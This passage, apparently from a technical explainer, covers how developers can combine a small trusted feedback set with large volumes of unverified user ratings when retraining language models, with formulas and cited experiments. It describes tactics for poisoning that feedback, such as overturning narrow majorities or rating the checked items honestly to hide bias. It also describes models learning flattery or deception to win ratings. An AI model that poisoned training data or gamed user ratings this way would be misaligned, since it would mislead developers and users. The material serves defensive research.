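# Combining a Small Trusted Feedback Signal with Abundant Untrusted User Feedback

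## Background: two sources of feedback, one small and trusted

Developers can keep training a language model after its release, using feedback from the people who use it. Users rate its answers, edit them, abandon them or write back to complain. This feedback is cheap and plentiful, but nobody has verified it. Some users make mistakes, many share the same blind spots, and a few may try to do damage. Developers can also use a much smaller set of examples or ratings that their own staff or paid annotators have checked. The question is how far this small set can correct the faults in the user feedback.

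The trusted set contains k checked items. The untrusted feedback consists of n unverified ratings, choices and behaviours, where n is normally far larger than k. The corruption rate, λ, is the probability that a given piece of untrusted feedback is arbitrary or hostile. The honest fraction, α, is the share of untrusted feedback that is reliable, so α = 1 − λ when every item has the same corruption rate.

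Developers have good reasons to want user feedback despite its faults. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) mention that it saves the cost of annotators, tracks what keeps customers satisfied, and could let a model adapt to individual people.

### One training cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in language models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on the behaviour of the programmers who use it. The editor records what users do with the model's work, and Cursor turns billions of tokens (fragments of words or code) from these interactions into a reward signal, a number that scores the model's output. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output,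 to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Cursor runs a suite of tests on the new version and, if it shows no significant decline, releases it to users, whose reactions supply the next round of feedback. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In one comparison between versions, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

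Speed matters because once a model's weights have changed, reactions to the earlier version are a poorer guide to what the current one should do differently. Engineers call feedback on the current version "on-policy" data.

Developers choose how to turn a user's reaction into a number. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of its reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 when the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of being accepted. Different reward values would make the model show suggestions more or less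 often, even with the same user behaviour.

Chat assistants get less evidence. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained on the "Love" reactions that people can leave on messages from Meta's assistant, and found them on roughly 0.1% of messages. Users' follow-up messages are more plentiful. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes a method that uses a complaint to rewrite the unsatisfactory answer, then trains on the result. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that a model often answers better once it has seen the user's follow-up, and describes how to train the model towards that better behaviour without ratings. However, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of users' follow-ups helped with short, human-written test questions but not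 with longer, more complex ones.

### From reactions to new weights

Preference tuning trains a model to make approved outputs more likely and disapproved ones less likely. It often relies on a reward model, a second network that learns from past ratings to score outputs that nobody has rated. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

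*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for the separate network. Its method, DPO, learns directly from pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one relative to a fixed reference model. Chatbot users seldom supply pairs, since they mostly see one answer and give it a thumbs up or down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that learns from single approvals and disapprovals. In the paper's tests, it matched or beat DPO on models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues run KTO repeatedly, each time on user ratings of the latest version of the model, as a simplified laboratory form of the whole cycle.

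In their standard form, these methods treat each rating as accurate. A false rating also affects the scores of other answers, because a reward model generalises. If enough people approve of one flattering reply, flattering replies to other questions score higher too.

### Independent error, shared bias and hostile feedback

Untrusted feedback can go wrong in three ways that need different treatment. To see why, suppose users vote between two answers, A and B, where A is better, and the developer trains a model towards whichever answer gets more than half the votes.

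Independent error means that each user sometimes makes mistakes unrelated to anyone else's. If each vote goes to A with probability 0.7, the share of votes for A varies around 70% with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is 4.6 percentage points for 100 votes and less than half a point for 10,000. Shared bias shifts every user's votes in the same direction. For example, if B flatters the reader, the probability of a vote for A might drop to 0.45 for every user. Hostile feedback comes from people who choose their votes to do harm. For example, an attacker might hold 30% of the accounts and always vote for B, while the remaining users still vote for A with probability 0.7.

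| Fault in the votes | Expected share for A | Chance that A wins, 100 votes | Chance that A wins, 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent error | 70% | over 99.99% | practically 100% |
| Shared bias | 45% | about 13% | practically 0% |
| Attacker with 30% of accounts | 49% | about 35% | about 0.4% |

Volume cures independent error. Under shared bias, or under an attack of this size, extra votes only make the wrong result more certain.

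An attacker who knows the voting rule can also do much better than the table suggests. Overturning an honest 70–30 majority takes about 29% of the accounts, but overturning a 52–48 majority takes fewer than 4%, or 385 accounts in 10,000. If only one person has rated an answer, a single account decides the result. If the developer discounts users who often disagree with the majority, attackers can vote honestly on everything except the few comparisons they want to change. Supplying feedback in order to change what a model learns is called poisoning.

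Users can share a bias without any of them being malicious, and there is good evidence of this in real products. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied thumbs-up reactions to Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a network that predicts thumbs-ups came to favour long answers over useful questions. Thumbs-ups also clustered at the end of conversations, where people exchange thanks and compliments. In the training data of Han and colleagues, messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to earn a heart, and users seldom rewarded a refusal even when refusing was right.

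User feedback is sometimes wrong simply because users cannot see what happened. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) let small models work for simulated users by day and trained them each night on the attempts accepted by a judge, a separate model that read the users' reactions. In one set of tests, the simulated customer could read the conversation but not the database that showed whether the task had been done. The judge read the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Reading the reactions more accurately would not have helped, because the customers did not have the information. Across 97 two-week runs on a different task, online shopping, the share of failures among the accepted attempts strongly predicted the final result (a rank correlation of −0.81). Because the users were simulated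 and the models very small, the 80% figure should not be applied to a commercial product.

A bias that users share does more harm in a training cycle than in a single poll, because each new version of the model moves towards whatever the bias rewards. This can lead to feedback gaming, in which a model learns to win good ratings by means its developer would reject, such as flattery or deception.

### What makes feedback trusted

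A feedback item is trusted if the developer can vouch for where it came from and how it was checked. This means the developer knows who made the judgement and what standard they used, the judge had the information they needed (for example, the database record as well as the conversation), and no outsider could have tampered with the result. A trusted label can still be wrong, because these conditions only cover how it was produced.

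Nie and colleagues measured how noisy checked labels can be. Three annotators independently judged which of two replies was more engaging, for a sample of pairs from user traffic. When the researchers tested reward models against one randomly chosen annotator's label, training appeared to barely help, with accuracy moving from 59% to between 59% and 60%. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same models rose from about 67% to about 71%. Models trained on the single, often conflicting labels did about as well as those trained only on unanimous ones. For a subjective quality such as engagement, careful checking therefore seems to matter more in the test set than in the training set. Nie and colleagues add that factual tasks may need stricter agreement throughout.

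Trusted labels also become less useful over time. A reward model trained on Meta's annotations up to late September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of the choices in the September batch but only 57.2% of those in the October batch, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who retrains continually therefore can't rely on a single set of k checked items.

The trusted set may also not represent everyday users. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators who follow written guidelines may have different priorities. This objection is hard to dismiss on questions of taste, because users know best what they like. But users are much less reliable judges of whether a booking went through or a medical claim is true.

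Besides the cost of wages, enlarging the trusted set reduces users' privacy if people have to read private conversations to do it. According to leaked documents described in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and some of those chats contain sensitive personal information.

### Four places to use it

Trusted feedback can enter the cycle as extra training examples, a weight on each user or item, a reference for filtering updates, or a release gate.

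The simplest option is to add the trusted items to the training data, but the untrusted ones can easily swamp them. A thousand checked ratings among a million unchecked ones make up 0.1% of the total. Developers get round this by using the checked material separately and giving it more weight. Han and colleagues trained one reward model on users' heart reactions and two more, for helpfulness and safety, on annotators' judgements. They fixed the weights of helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and tried 0.1 and 0.3 for the hearts. Nie and colleagues went further, making annotators' preferences the main reward and using predicted user reactions only to help rank candidate answers for the training data. The balance is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 partly to changes, including a new thumbs-up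 and thumbs-down signal, that together weakened the primary reward signal.

A developer can instead use the trusted set to decide how much weight to give each user or item. The developer checks a sample of each user's ratings and gives more weight to a user whose ratings match the developer's 19 times out of 20 than to one whose ratings match 11 times out of 20. This weight also applies to the ratings nobody checked, so a few checks can inform the use of many ratings, provided that users are as reliable on unchecked ratings as on checked ones.

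A developer can use the trusted set to filter changes to the model. The developer computes the change in weights that training on the trusted examples alone would produce and compares it with the change from each batch of user feedback. If a batch would move the weights in a different direction, the developer shrinks its change or discards it.

A release gate is a test that a newly trained version must pass before users receive it, like Cursor's battery of tests. A gate uses the trusted items only to decide whether to release a version, not to update its weights, so it can stop a bad version without making a better one. Han and colleagues recommend gating releases on the scores from their heart-predicting model, which closely tracked the real rate of hearts across ten versions of the assistant (a correlation of 0.95). They recommend this only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy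 and safety, because a gate based on these scores alone would mostly reward a cheerful tone.

### The contamination model and worst-case guarantees

To prove anything about such schemes, mathematicians need a precise description of bad data. The standard one in robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, is the contamination model of the statistician Peter Huber: with probability λ, an arbitrary item takes the place of a genuine one. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give each item its own rate. Item i is

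Z_i = (1 − B_i) X_i + B_i X̃_i,

where X_i is a genuine observation, X̃_i is anything whatever, and B_i is a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability λ_i. The adversary may look at all the genuine data before choosing the replacements. In this notation the trusted set is k items with λ_i = 0, and the untrusted feedback is n items with some larger λ. Setting the trusted rate to exactly zero is of course an idealisation.

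A worst-case guarantee is a limit on the error that holds for every genuine distribution in a stated class and for every set of replacements an adversary could choose. Some guarantees limit the average error, and others limit the error in all but a small fraction of cases. The smallest limit that any method can achieve is the minimax rate. In a plain average of n yes-or-no votes, chance error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while corruption at rate λ can shift the expected result by as much as λ. With 10,000 votes and λ = 0.05, chance contributes about half a percentage point of error and the adversary up to five points. Collecting more votes at the same corruption rate reduces the chance error but not the maximum error from the adversary.

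Such a guarantee is useful because nobody has to guess the attacker's strategy, but it holds only if its assumptions do, and two of them fit user feedback poorly. First, the coin tosses are assumed to be independent, whereas one hostile person may send a thousand ratings and choose exactly which answers to rate. Some researchers study stronger adversaries for this reason. Second, the model does not treat shared bias separately. If votes swayed by flattery count as corrupt, λ may be very large. If they count as genuine, the guarantee covers an accurate estimate of a biased opinion.

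Chaudhuri and colleagues note that robust estimation is in general impossible when λ_i is one half or more for every item. In a vote, for example, if 70% of honest users prefer A and an adversary who controls half of the votes casts 30% of them for A, the total is an even split. The total is also even if only 30% of honest users prefer A and the adversary casts 70% of its votes for A, so no analysis of these votes can distinguish the two cases. With a small trusted set of 25 verified votes, a simple majority identifies the right case about 98% of the time, however large n is. Harder problems leave more than two candidate answers. For these, list-decodable learning can produce a short list with at least one accurate answer, and the trusted set can then be used to choose from it.

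## How much weight untrusted feedback deserves when most of it is honest

When most user feedback is honest, the developer has to decide how much a million unchecked ratings should change an estimate based on a hundred checked ones. This question has an exact answer when the developer is estimating a single average, such as the mean score that careful judges would give a model's answers. Training a model involves estimating many quantities at once, but the same trade-off between bias and chance error applies to each of them.

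### A fixed bias

Suppose the k trusted ratings scatter around the true average θ with variance σ². The n user ratings have the same variance, but users share a bias b, so their ratings scatter around θ + b. The developer averages each group separately, then gives weight W to the users' average and 1 − W to the trusted one. The expected squared error of the result is

W²b² + W²σ²/n + (1 − W)²σ²/k.

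The first term comes from the bias and the other two from chance. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives W(b² + σ²/n) = (1 − W)σ²/k, and therefore

W = (σ²/k) / (σ²/k + σ²/n + b²).

If k = 100, n = 1,000,000, σ = 1 and b = 0.1, users rate a tenth of a standard deviation too high. The three terms in the denominator are then 0.01, 0.000001 and 0.01, so W is about one half, and the million user ratings together deserve about the same weight as the hundred trusted ones.

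Putting the best W back into the error formula shows what the user ratings are worth:

1/error = k/σ² + 1/(b² + σ²/n).

Each trusted rating adds 1/σ² to this total, so the user ratings are worth σ²/(b² + σ²/n) trusted ones. That value cannot exceed σ²/b², which is 100 in the example, however large n grows. The first thousand user ratings are worth 91 trusted ratings, the first ten thousand are worth 99, and the remaining 990,000 add about one more. Halving the bias would help far more, because it would raise the cap from 100 to 400.

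The next table varies the bias and keeps k, n and σ the same. "Typical error" is the square root of the expected squared error. The trusted ratings alone would give a typical error of 0.100.

| Bias b | Best weight W | Worth in trusted ratings | Typical error, all ratings pooled equally | Typical error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 9,900 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
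| 0.1 | 50% | 100 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 11 | 0.300 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1.000 | 0.0995 |

Pooling the ratings with equal weight works well only while the bias is small. At b = 0.1 it does no better than discarding the user ratings, and beyond that it does worse. In *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) derive the same result for "surrogate" data, which is easily obtained but may come from a different source than the one of interest. As the amount of surrogate data grows, the pooled estimate's error approaches that of training on surrogate data alone. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) similarly warn, in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, that when aligning language models, adding a few human-labelled comparisons to a large set labelled by an AI judge does not generally correct the judge's bias.

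With the best weight, by contrast, the user ratings never increase the error. Even ratings that are off by a standard deviation reduce it slightly. Jain and colleagues trace this to Stein's paradox, a result in statistics showing that pulling an estimate towards an arbitrary point, by a carefully chosen amount, can make it more accurate on average.

The best weight depends on b, which the developer doesn't know. Comparing the two averages gives an estimate of b, but with 100 trusted ratings its standard error is about 0.1, as large as the bias itself, so the developer could easily mistake a bias of 0.1 for none. For one average, then, a weight estimated from the data may do worse than ignoring the users. In Stein's analysis, when at least three quantities are estimated together, the data contain enough information to set a weight that helps on average. This applies to normally distributed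 noise, and the improvement may be small if the user data are far off.

### Hostile corruption

An attacker can choose any bias up to λ times the width of the rating scale, and the developer has to set the weights without knowing which one the attacker will pick.

Chaudhuri and colleagues solve this problem for items with different corruption rates λ_i, which the developer knows in advance. If every rating lies within a distance r of zero, the smallest squared error that any method can guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

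r² × min over t of [1/N(t) + t²],

where N(t) is the number of items with a corruption rate of t or less. A very simple method achieves it. The developer picks a cutoff t, discards every item with a higher corruption rate, and averages the rest. A higher cutoff lets in more data, which reduces the chance error 1/N(t), but it also lets in more corruption, which raises t².

With k trusted items at rate zero and n user items at rate λ, only two cutoffs matter. One keeps only the trusted items and gives 1/k, and the other keeps everything and gives 1/(k + n) + λ². For k = 100 and a million user ratings, keeping only the trusted items gives 0.01. If λ = 0.2, keeping everything gives about 0.04, so the developer should drop all the user ratings. If λ = 0.05, it gives about 0.0025, so the developer should keep them.

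The two figures are equal when λ² = 1/k − 1/(k + n). Since n is much larger than k, untrusted data help when λ is below about 1/√k. This threshold is 10% for 100 trusted items, 3.2% for 1,000 and 1% for 10,000, so a developer with a larger trusted set should be stricter about the user feedback it adds. Here too, the user feedback is worth at most roughly 1/λ² trusted items, or 400 when λ = 0.05.

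The theorem does not specify the constant factor, so 1/√k is a rule of thumb. For a yes-or-no question on which honest opinion divides evenly, the break-even point is exactly 1/√k, because the attacker can shift the result by λ/2 and the typical chance error of k trusted votes is 1/(2√k). If honest opinion divides 70–30, the attacker can shift the result further toward the minority answer, and the break-even point drops to about 0.65/√k.

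Discarding every item above a cutoff seems wasteful, and Chaudhuri and colleagues also work out a smoother scheme. They show that a weighted average with weights w_i has an expected squared error of at most

7r² × [Σ w_i² + 3(Σ w_i λ_i)²].

The weights that minimise this bound fall in a straight line as the corruption rate rises, until they reach zero. With only two groups of items, the total weight on user feedback is

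W = (1/k) / (1/k + 1/n + 3λ²),

which is the fixed-bias formula with σ set to 1 and 3λ² in place of b². At λ = 0.2 the user ratings now get 8% of the weight instead of none, and the part of the bound in brackets falls from 0.0100 to 0.0092. At λ = 0.05 they get 57%. The improvement over a cutoff can never exceed a constant factor. In simulations with 10,000 items, Chaudhuri and colleagues found a marginal gain from the smoother weights on bounded data and no clear gain on normally distributed data.

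A million ratings can be nearly useless even if 80% of them are honest. An attacker doesn't need half of the votes to hide which answer honest users prefer, as long as their majority is narrow. Suppose that either 45% or 55% of honest judgements favour answer A, and that the attacker controls a fifth of the ratings. By voting for A 70% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the attacker brings A's total share to 50% in both (in the first, 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 70%). The developer then has to rely on the 100 trusted votes, and a majority of those picks the wrong side about 16% of the time. The lower bound of Chaudhuri and colleagues generalises this argument. For any small difference that the developer wants to detect, an attacker can make every item whose corruption rate exceeds a certain level uninformative.

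To apply this theory, the developer has to know the corruption rates, at least to within a constant factor. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest estimating them from past performance, which works better for careless users than for an attacker who behaves well until the attack begins.

The rule also depends on ratings having a limited range. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) gives limits on the error from corruption that grow in proportion to λ for bounded data, but in proportion to √λ if only the variance is finite. Squaring √λ gives λ, so under the second limit the break-even point falls from about 1/√k to about 1/k, or from 10% to 1% with 100 trusted items. Thumbs and star ratings are bounded, but signals such as time spent in a conversation are not, so capping them before use is an easy precaution.

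Untrusted feedback can also deserve little weight even when most of it is honest. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) studies estimation as the corrupted share λ approaches one half. The effective number of samples shrinks from n to n(1 − 2λ), so a million ratings with 49% corruption count as 20,000. Corruption also adds a squared error on the order of σ²λ² log(e/(1 − 2λ)), where σ² is the variance of an honest rating. At 49% corruption this is about 1.2σ², which matches the expected squared error of a single trusted rating up to a constant factor.

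Finally, the theory is incomplete for problems with many dimensions, which include nearly everything in machine learning. For bounded data, the rate above is tight in any number of dimensions. For linear regression and for estimating the mean of normally distributed data in d dimensions, the method of Chaudhuri and colleagues guarantees a squared error of about d/N(t) + t², but their lower bound is smaller by a factor of √d. With d = 10,000, a better method might cut the squared error by a factor of up to 100, or none might exist. Under this guarantee, the break-even point rises from 1/√k to about √(d/k), because the developer has to estimate more unknowns from the same trusted items and so needs outside help more. With 10,000 trusted items and 100 dimensions, user feedback would be worth keeping at corruption rates up to about 10% instead of 1%. When d exceeds k, as it does for any large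 network, the guarantee for the trusted items alone becomes useless. Results on semi-verified learning, which deals with mostly dishonest data, show that error need not grow with d in this way.

### Learning the weights from the trusted set

In practice, the developer has to use the trusted set to find a value for b or λ, and the most direct way is trial and error. Jain and colleagues train a model at each of several weights, test each model on held-out data from the source of interest, and keep the best.

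They tested this by training models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with IMDB reviews as the real data and Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the surrogate. Training with the best weight consistently beat training on either source alone, while adding more surrogate data without weights could make the results worse. They found similar patterns with images and with data on cancer patients, where men's records served as surrogate data for women's. In one simulation, surrogate data completely unrelated to the real problem still reduced the error slightly, as Stein's paradox would suggest.

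However, the film-review test reserved 10,000 real reviews for choosing the weight, and these are trusted labels too. A developer with only 100 checked items would have to split them between training and choosing the weight, and would choose it much less accurately.

Jain and colleagues offer a way to reduce the number of trials. They propose a scaling law, an approximate formula for how error depends on the amounts of data and the weight. With W as the weight on surrogate data, it is

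excess error ≈ W²E_s(∞) + [W²(E_s(n) − E_s(∞))^(1/β) + (1 − W)²E_t(k)^(1/β)]^β.

E_t(k) and E_s(n) are the excess errors after training on k real examples alone and n surrogate examples alone, and E_s(∞) is the excess error that would remain with unlimited surrogate data. The exponent β describes how quickly error falls as data grow. When β = 1, the formula reduces to the error of the weighted average above. The developer trains models on each source separately, fits the two curves, and calculates the best weight and how much surrogate data to collect. The law predicted the results well on most of the datasets tested, but it is an approximation, and the researchers expect it to fail if error falls at very different speeds on the two sources. It also assumes that surrogate data come from a fixed distribution, so it offers no protection against an attacker who changes tactics after the developer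 has fitted the curves.

A single weight for all user feedback also treats a careful group of users like a careless one. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, give each source its own weight, based on how far it differs from a small trusted reference set. They measure the difference with a quantity called discrepancy. For source i it is

d_i = max over h of |error of h on source i − error of h on the reference set|,

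where h ranges over every model that the developer might train. A source has a high discrepancy if some model would look good on it and bad on the trusted data, or the other way round. Differences that could never affect the choice of model don't count. To find such a model for a yes-or-no task, Konstantinov and Lampert flip the labels in one of the two datasets and train a classifier on both together. A classifier that succeeds at this is right about one dataset and wrong about the other.

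The weights v_i then minimise

Σ v_i d_i + c √(Σ v_i²/m_i),

where m_i is the number of items from source i and the weights add up to one. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set. The second favours spreading the weight over as much data as possible. The constant c sets the balance, and the developer chooses it by testing on the trusted data. If c is very large, every item counts equally. If c is close to zero, all the weight goes to the closest source, which is the reference set itself if the developer includes it among the sources.

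Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on Amazon reviews of 957 products. For each product, they used 100 of its reviews as the reference set and 100 reviews of each of the other products as the untrusted sources. The task was again to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Weights based on discrepancy | 28.9% |
| Reference set only | 30.1% |
| All data pooled | 31.2% |
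| Medians of separately trained models | 32.5–32.9% |

The pooled model did worse than the model trained on the reference set, despite having almost a thousand times as much data. The weighted model beat both, but it beat the reference-set model by only 1.2 percentage points. However, these sources were just irrelevant, and nobody had tampered with them.

In a second experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert damaged data deliberately, for example by shuffling labels and blurring images. They divided a collection of animal pictures into 60 groups of 500, kept one as the reference set and corrupted up to all 59 of the others. At each level of corruption they ran 510 comparisons, covering 85 classification tasks and six kinds of damage. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, their method clearly beat training on the reference set alone in 442 comparisons and was never clearly worse. With all 59 corrupted,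 it matched training on the reference set alone. Methods based on medians failed once most sources were corrupted, because without a reference set they need an honest majority.

A small trusted set measures each source imprecisely. If a model has an error rate of 30%, its measured error on 100 trusted items has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Searching over many models for the largest gap makes chance differences even bigger. A slightly wrong source will therefore pass for a good one. This is less serious than it sounds, because the smallest bias that k trusted items can detect and the smallest bias that matters both shrink in proportion to 1/√k. But a deliberate attacker can keep the bias just below the detectable level.

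The guarantee of Konstantinov and Lampert also assumes a weak adversary, who can choose the distribution a source draws from but not the individual items. Their later paper with two co-authors, *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020), studies an adversary who can see all the data and replace whole sources with anything. It assumes that there is no trusted set and that attackers control a share λ of the sources. They prove that merging all the data and training on it is never safe, however much data there is. On some problems where a perfect classifier exists, an attacker has at least a 5% chance of pushing the error above λ/(8(1 − λ)), about 3% when λ = 0.2.

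Keeping the sources separate helps. One method compares every source with every other, keeps those close to at least half of the rest, and trains on those. It works if fewer than half of the sources are hostile. With m items per source, its excess error shrinks roughly as 1/√(number of honest items) + λ/√m, where λ is the fraction of sources that are hostile.

The second term matters for user feedback because it doesn't depend on the number of sources. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that some such term is unavoidable, since no method can guarantee an error below about λ/(8m), even with infinitely many sources. Signing up more users who leave two or three ratings each will not remove the effect of the hostile ones, because so few ratings give little evidence about who is hostile. More ratings from each user would help, which is also why reputation schemes for individual users need some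 rating history. Developers can partly address the problem by grouping users, for example by region or account type, but an attacker who spreads accounts evenly across the groups will slightly corrupt every group.

### Subtracting the bias

Every method so far gives biased feedback less weight. If the developer has both a user rating and a checked rating for the same items, there is an alternative, which is to measure the bias and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this idea in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Its basic estimate is

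(average user rating over all n items) + (average of checked rating minus user rating over the k trusted items).

Suppose users approve of 80% of a model's answers. In a random sample of 100 answers, users approved of 78 and the developer's checkers approved of 66. The correction is −12 points, so the estimate is 68%. *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls this correction the "rectifier" and describes the procedure as drawing a conclusion from the large dataset, then correcting its bias. The abundant labels originally came from a machine-learning model, but user ratings can replace them because the correction makes no assumption about how the labels were produced.

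A bias that all users share equally costs nothing under this method, because it cancels. What remains is the chance error in the correction, which depends on how closely user ratings follow the checked ratings from one item to the next. If they follow them poorly, the basic estimate can be worse than the trusted ratings alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the user ratings by a factor τ:

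(average checked rating) + τ × (average user rating over n items − average user rating over the k trusted items).

Setting τ = 0 ignores the user ratings, and τ = 1 gives the basic version. With the best τ and a very large n, the squared error is σ²(1 − ρ²)/k, where ρ is the correlation between user ratings and trusted ratings on the same items. The estimate is then as accurate as one from k/(1 − ρ²) trusted ratings alone. With k = 100, that is equivalent to 526 trusted ratings at a correlation of 0.9, 133 at 0.5, and 110 at 0.3.

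Weighting adds a fixed amount to the value of the trusted set, equivalent to at most σ²/b² ratings, while correction multiplies that value. The better choice therefore depends on how many trusted ratings there are. With b = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, weighting is better below about 300 trusted ratings and correction above that.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, combine the two. They point out that a correction which removes all bias leaves a minimum of chance error that only more trusted labels can reduce. Their method accepts some bias in exchange for less chance error. If S is the variance that remains after the best correction, the weight on the part of the training signal that removes the bias is

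a = b² / (b² + S/k).

This matches the formula for W, because 1 − a equals W when n is very large and S replaces σ². In the example of a single average, the combined value is k/(1 − ρ²) + σ²/b² trusted ratings, or 233 with k = 100, ρ = 0.5 and b = 0.1. The method still has to estimate b. Frankel and colleagues split the trusted data into two halves, measure the bias in each and multiply the two measurements. Chance errors in the two halves are independent, so on average they don't inflate the product, whereas they would inflate the square of a single measurement.

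Frankel and colleagues tested this on reward models, using about 80,000 human preferences. They kept 5% of the human labels, roughly 3,900, and had weaker models label the rest. The weaker models made systematic errors, such as overrating long or heavily formatted answers, so the test imitates shared bias fairly well. They scored each reward model by the share of held-out human preferences it predicted correctly.

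| Agreement of cheap labels with humans | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Full bias correction | Partial correction (ABC-Align) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (chance) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling helped with good labels and hurt with bad ones, as the theory predicts, and the corrected versions never did worse than the trusted labels alone. It seems odd that the 74% labeller produced a better reward model than the 82% labeller, and that labels at chance level still added five points. Stein's paradox might explain part of the gain from chance-level labels. The table gives no margins of error, so differences of a few points deserve some caution.

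Frankel and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with DPO on about 60,000 preference pairs. With 5% trusted labels, their method correctly ranked 72% of held-out pairs, while trusted labels alone reached 68% even when they made up 30% of the data. However, the untrusted labels in this test were correct labels with 10% flipped at random, so their errors were independent, which is the easiest kind to deal with. For image generators, *DeDPO* (2026) reports that training on corrected synthetic preferences matched or beat training on fully human-labelled data.

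Paired ratings also limit what an attacker can achieve. In the earlier example, an attacker with a fifth of the ratings made a million votes look evenly split whether honest opinion stood at 45% or 55%. Suppose the developer can now see how users voted on the 100 trusted items, and honest users agree with the checkers. If the attacker votes without regard to the item, the basic correction makes the 100 trusted votes worth about 244, and the chance of picking the wrong side falls from 16% to about 6%. If the attacker instead contradicts the checkers as often as possible while keeping the total at 50%, the trusted votes are still worth about 148. The 1/√k rule therefore applies when checked and unchecked ratings concern different items, but collecting both on the same items makes heavily corrupted feedback useful.

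This advantage depends on the trusted set being representative, meaning that the bias on the k checked items is the same, on average, as the bias on the n unchecked ones. A random sample of the items that users rated guarantees this, unlike a set of difficult questions written by experts, or a sample from last month if users or the model have changed since. Even a random sample describes only the conversations that people chose to rate.

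Xia and colleagues address part of this problem in their DPO version of the method. They compute the training loss with AI labels, then subtract the bias they measure on human-labelled pairs. When the human-labelled pairs come from a different distribution of answers, they weight each pair by how much more often it would occur in the target data. These weights make the trusted set less informative. Suppose coding questions make up 20% of the traffic but only 2 of 100 trusted items. Each of those 2 items then needs a weight of 10, and the 100 items are only about as informative as 38 representative ones. If the trusted set contains no coding questions, reweighting can't help.

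The bias estimate also depends on how the developer picks items to check. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on the method assumes a fixed sampling scheme, in which earlier answers don't influence what gets checked next. A developer who mainly checks suspicious ratings breaks this assumption and will overestimate the bias unless the calculation corrects for the selection, as newer versions of the method do. Users also must not be able to tell which items will be checked. An attacker who can will rate those items honestly and save the false ratings for the rest, so the measured bias will be close to zero.

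## What can be learned when most feedback is dishonest

If 90% of user feedback is hostile, then under the cutoff rule for known corruption rates, a developer with more than one or two trusted items should discard all the user feedback. The rule is sound for estimating a single average. But when the developer estimates thousands of quantities at once, even feedback this bad can help. The developer can use it to narrow the possible answers to a short list, then use the trusted set to choose one.

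### Why one answer is not enough

An attacker who controls half of the feedback can hide which of two answers honest users prefer, and can also hide how highly they score an answer. Suppose honest users score an answer at around 6 out of 10, and the attacker copies their scores and lowers each copy by three points. The developer sees two clusters of the same size and shape, one around 6 and one around 3, and can't tell which came from honest users. Any single estimate of the honest score could therefore be off by 1.5 points or more, no matter how many scores the developer collects.

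When the honest fraction α is smaller, an attacker can add more false copies of the honest cluster, up to two at α = 1/3 and nine at α = 0.1. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) ask whether this symmetry is the only serious obstacle. If it is, a developer who can't identify the right answer could still find a short list of answers that includes it.

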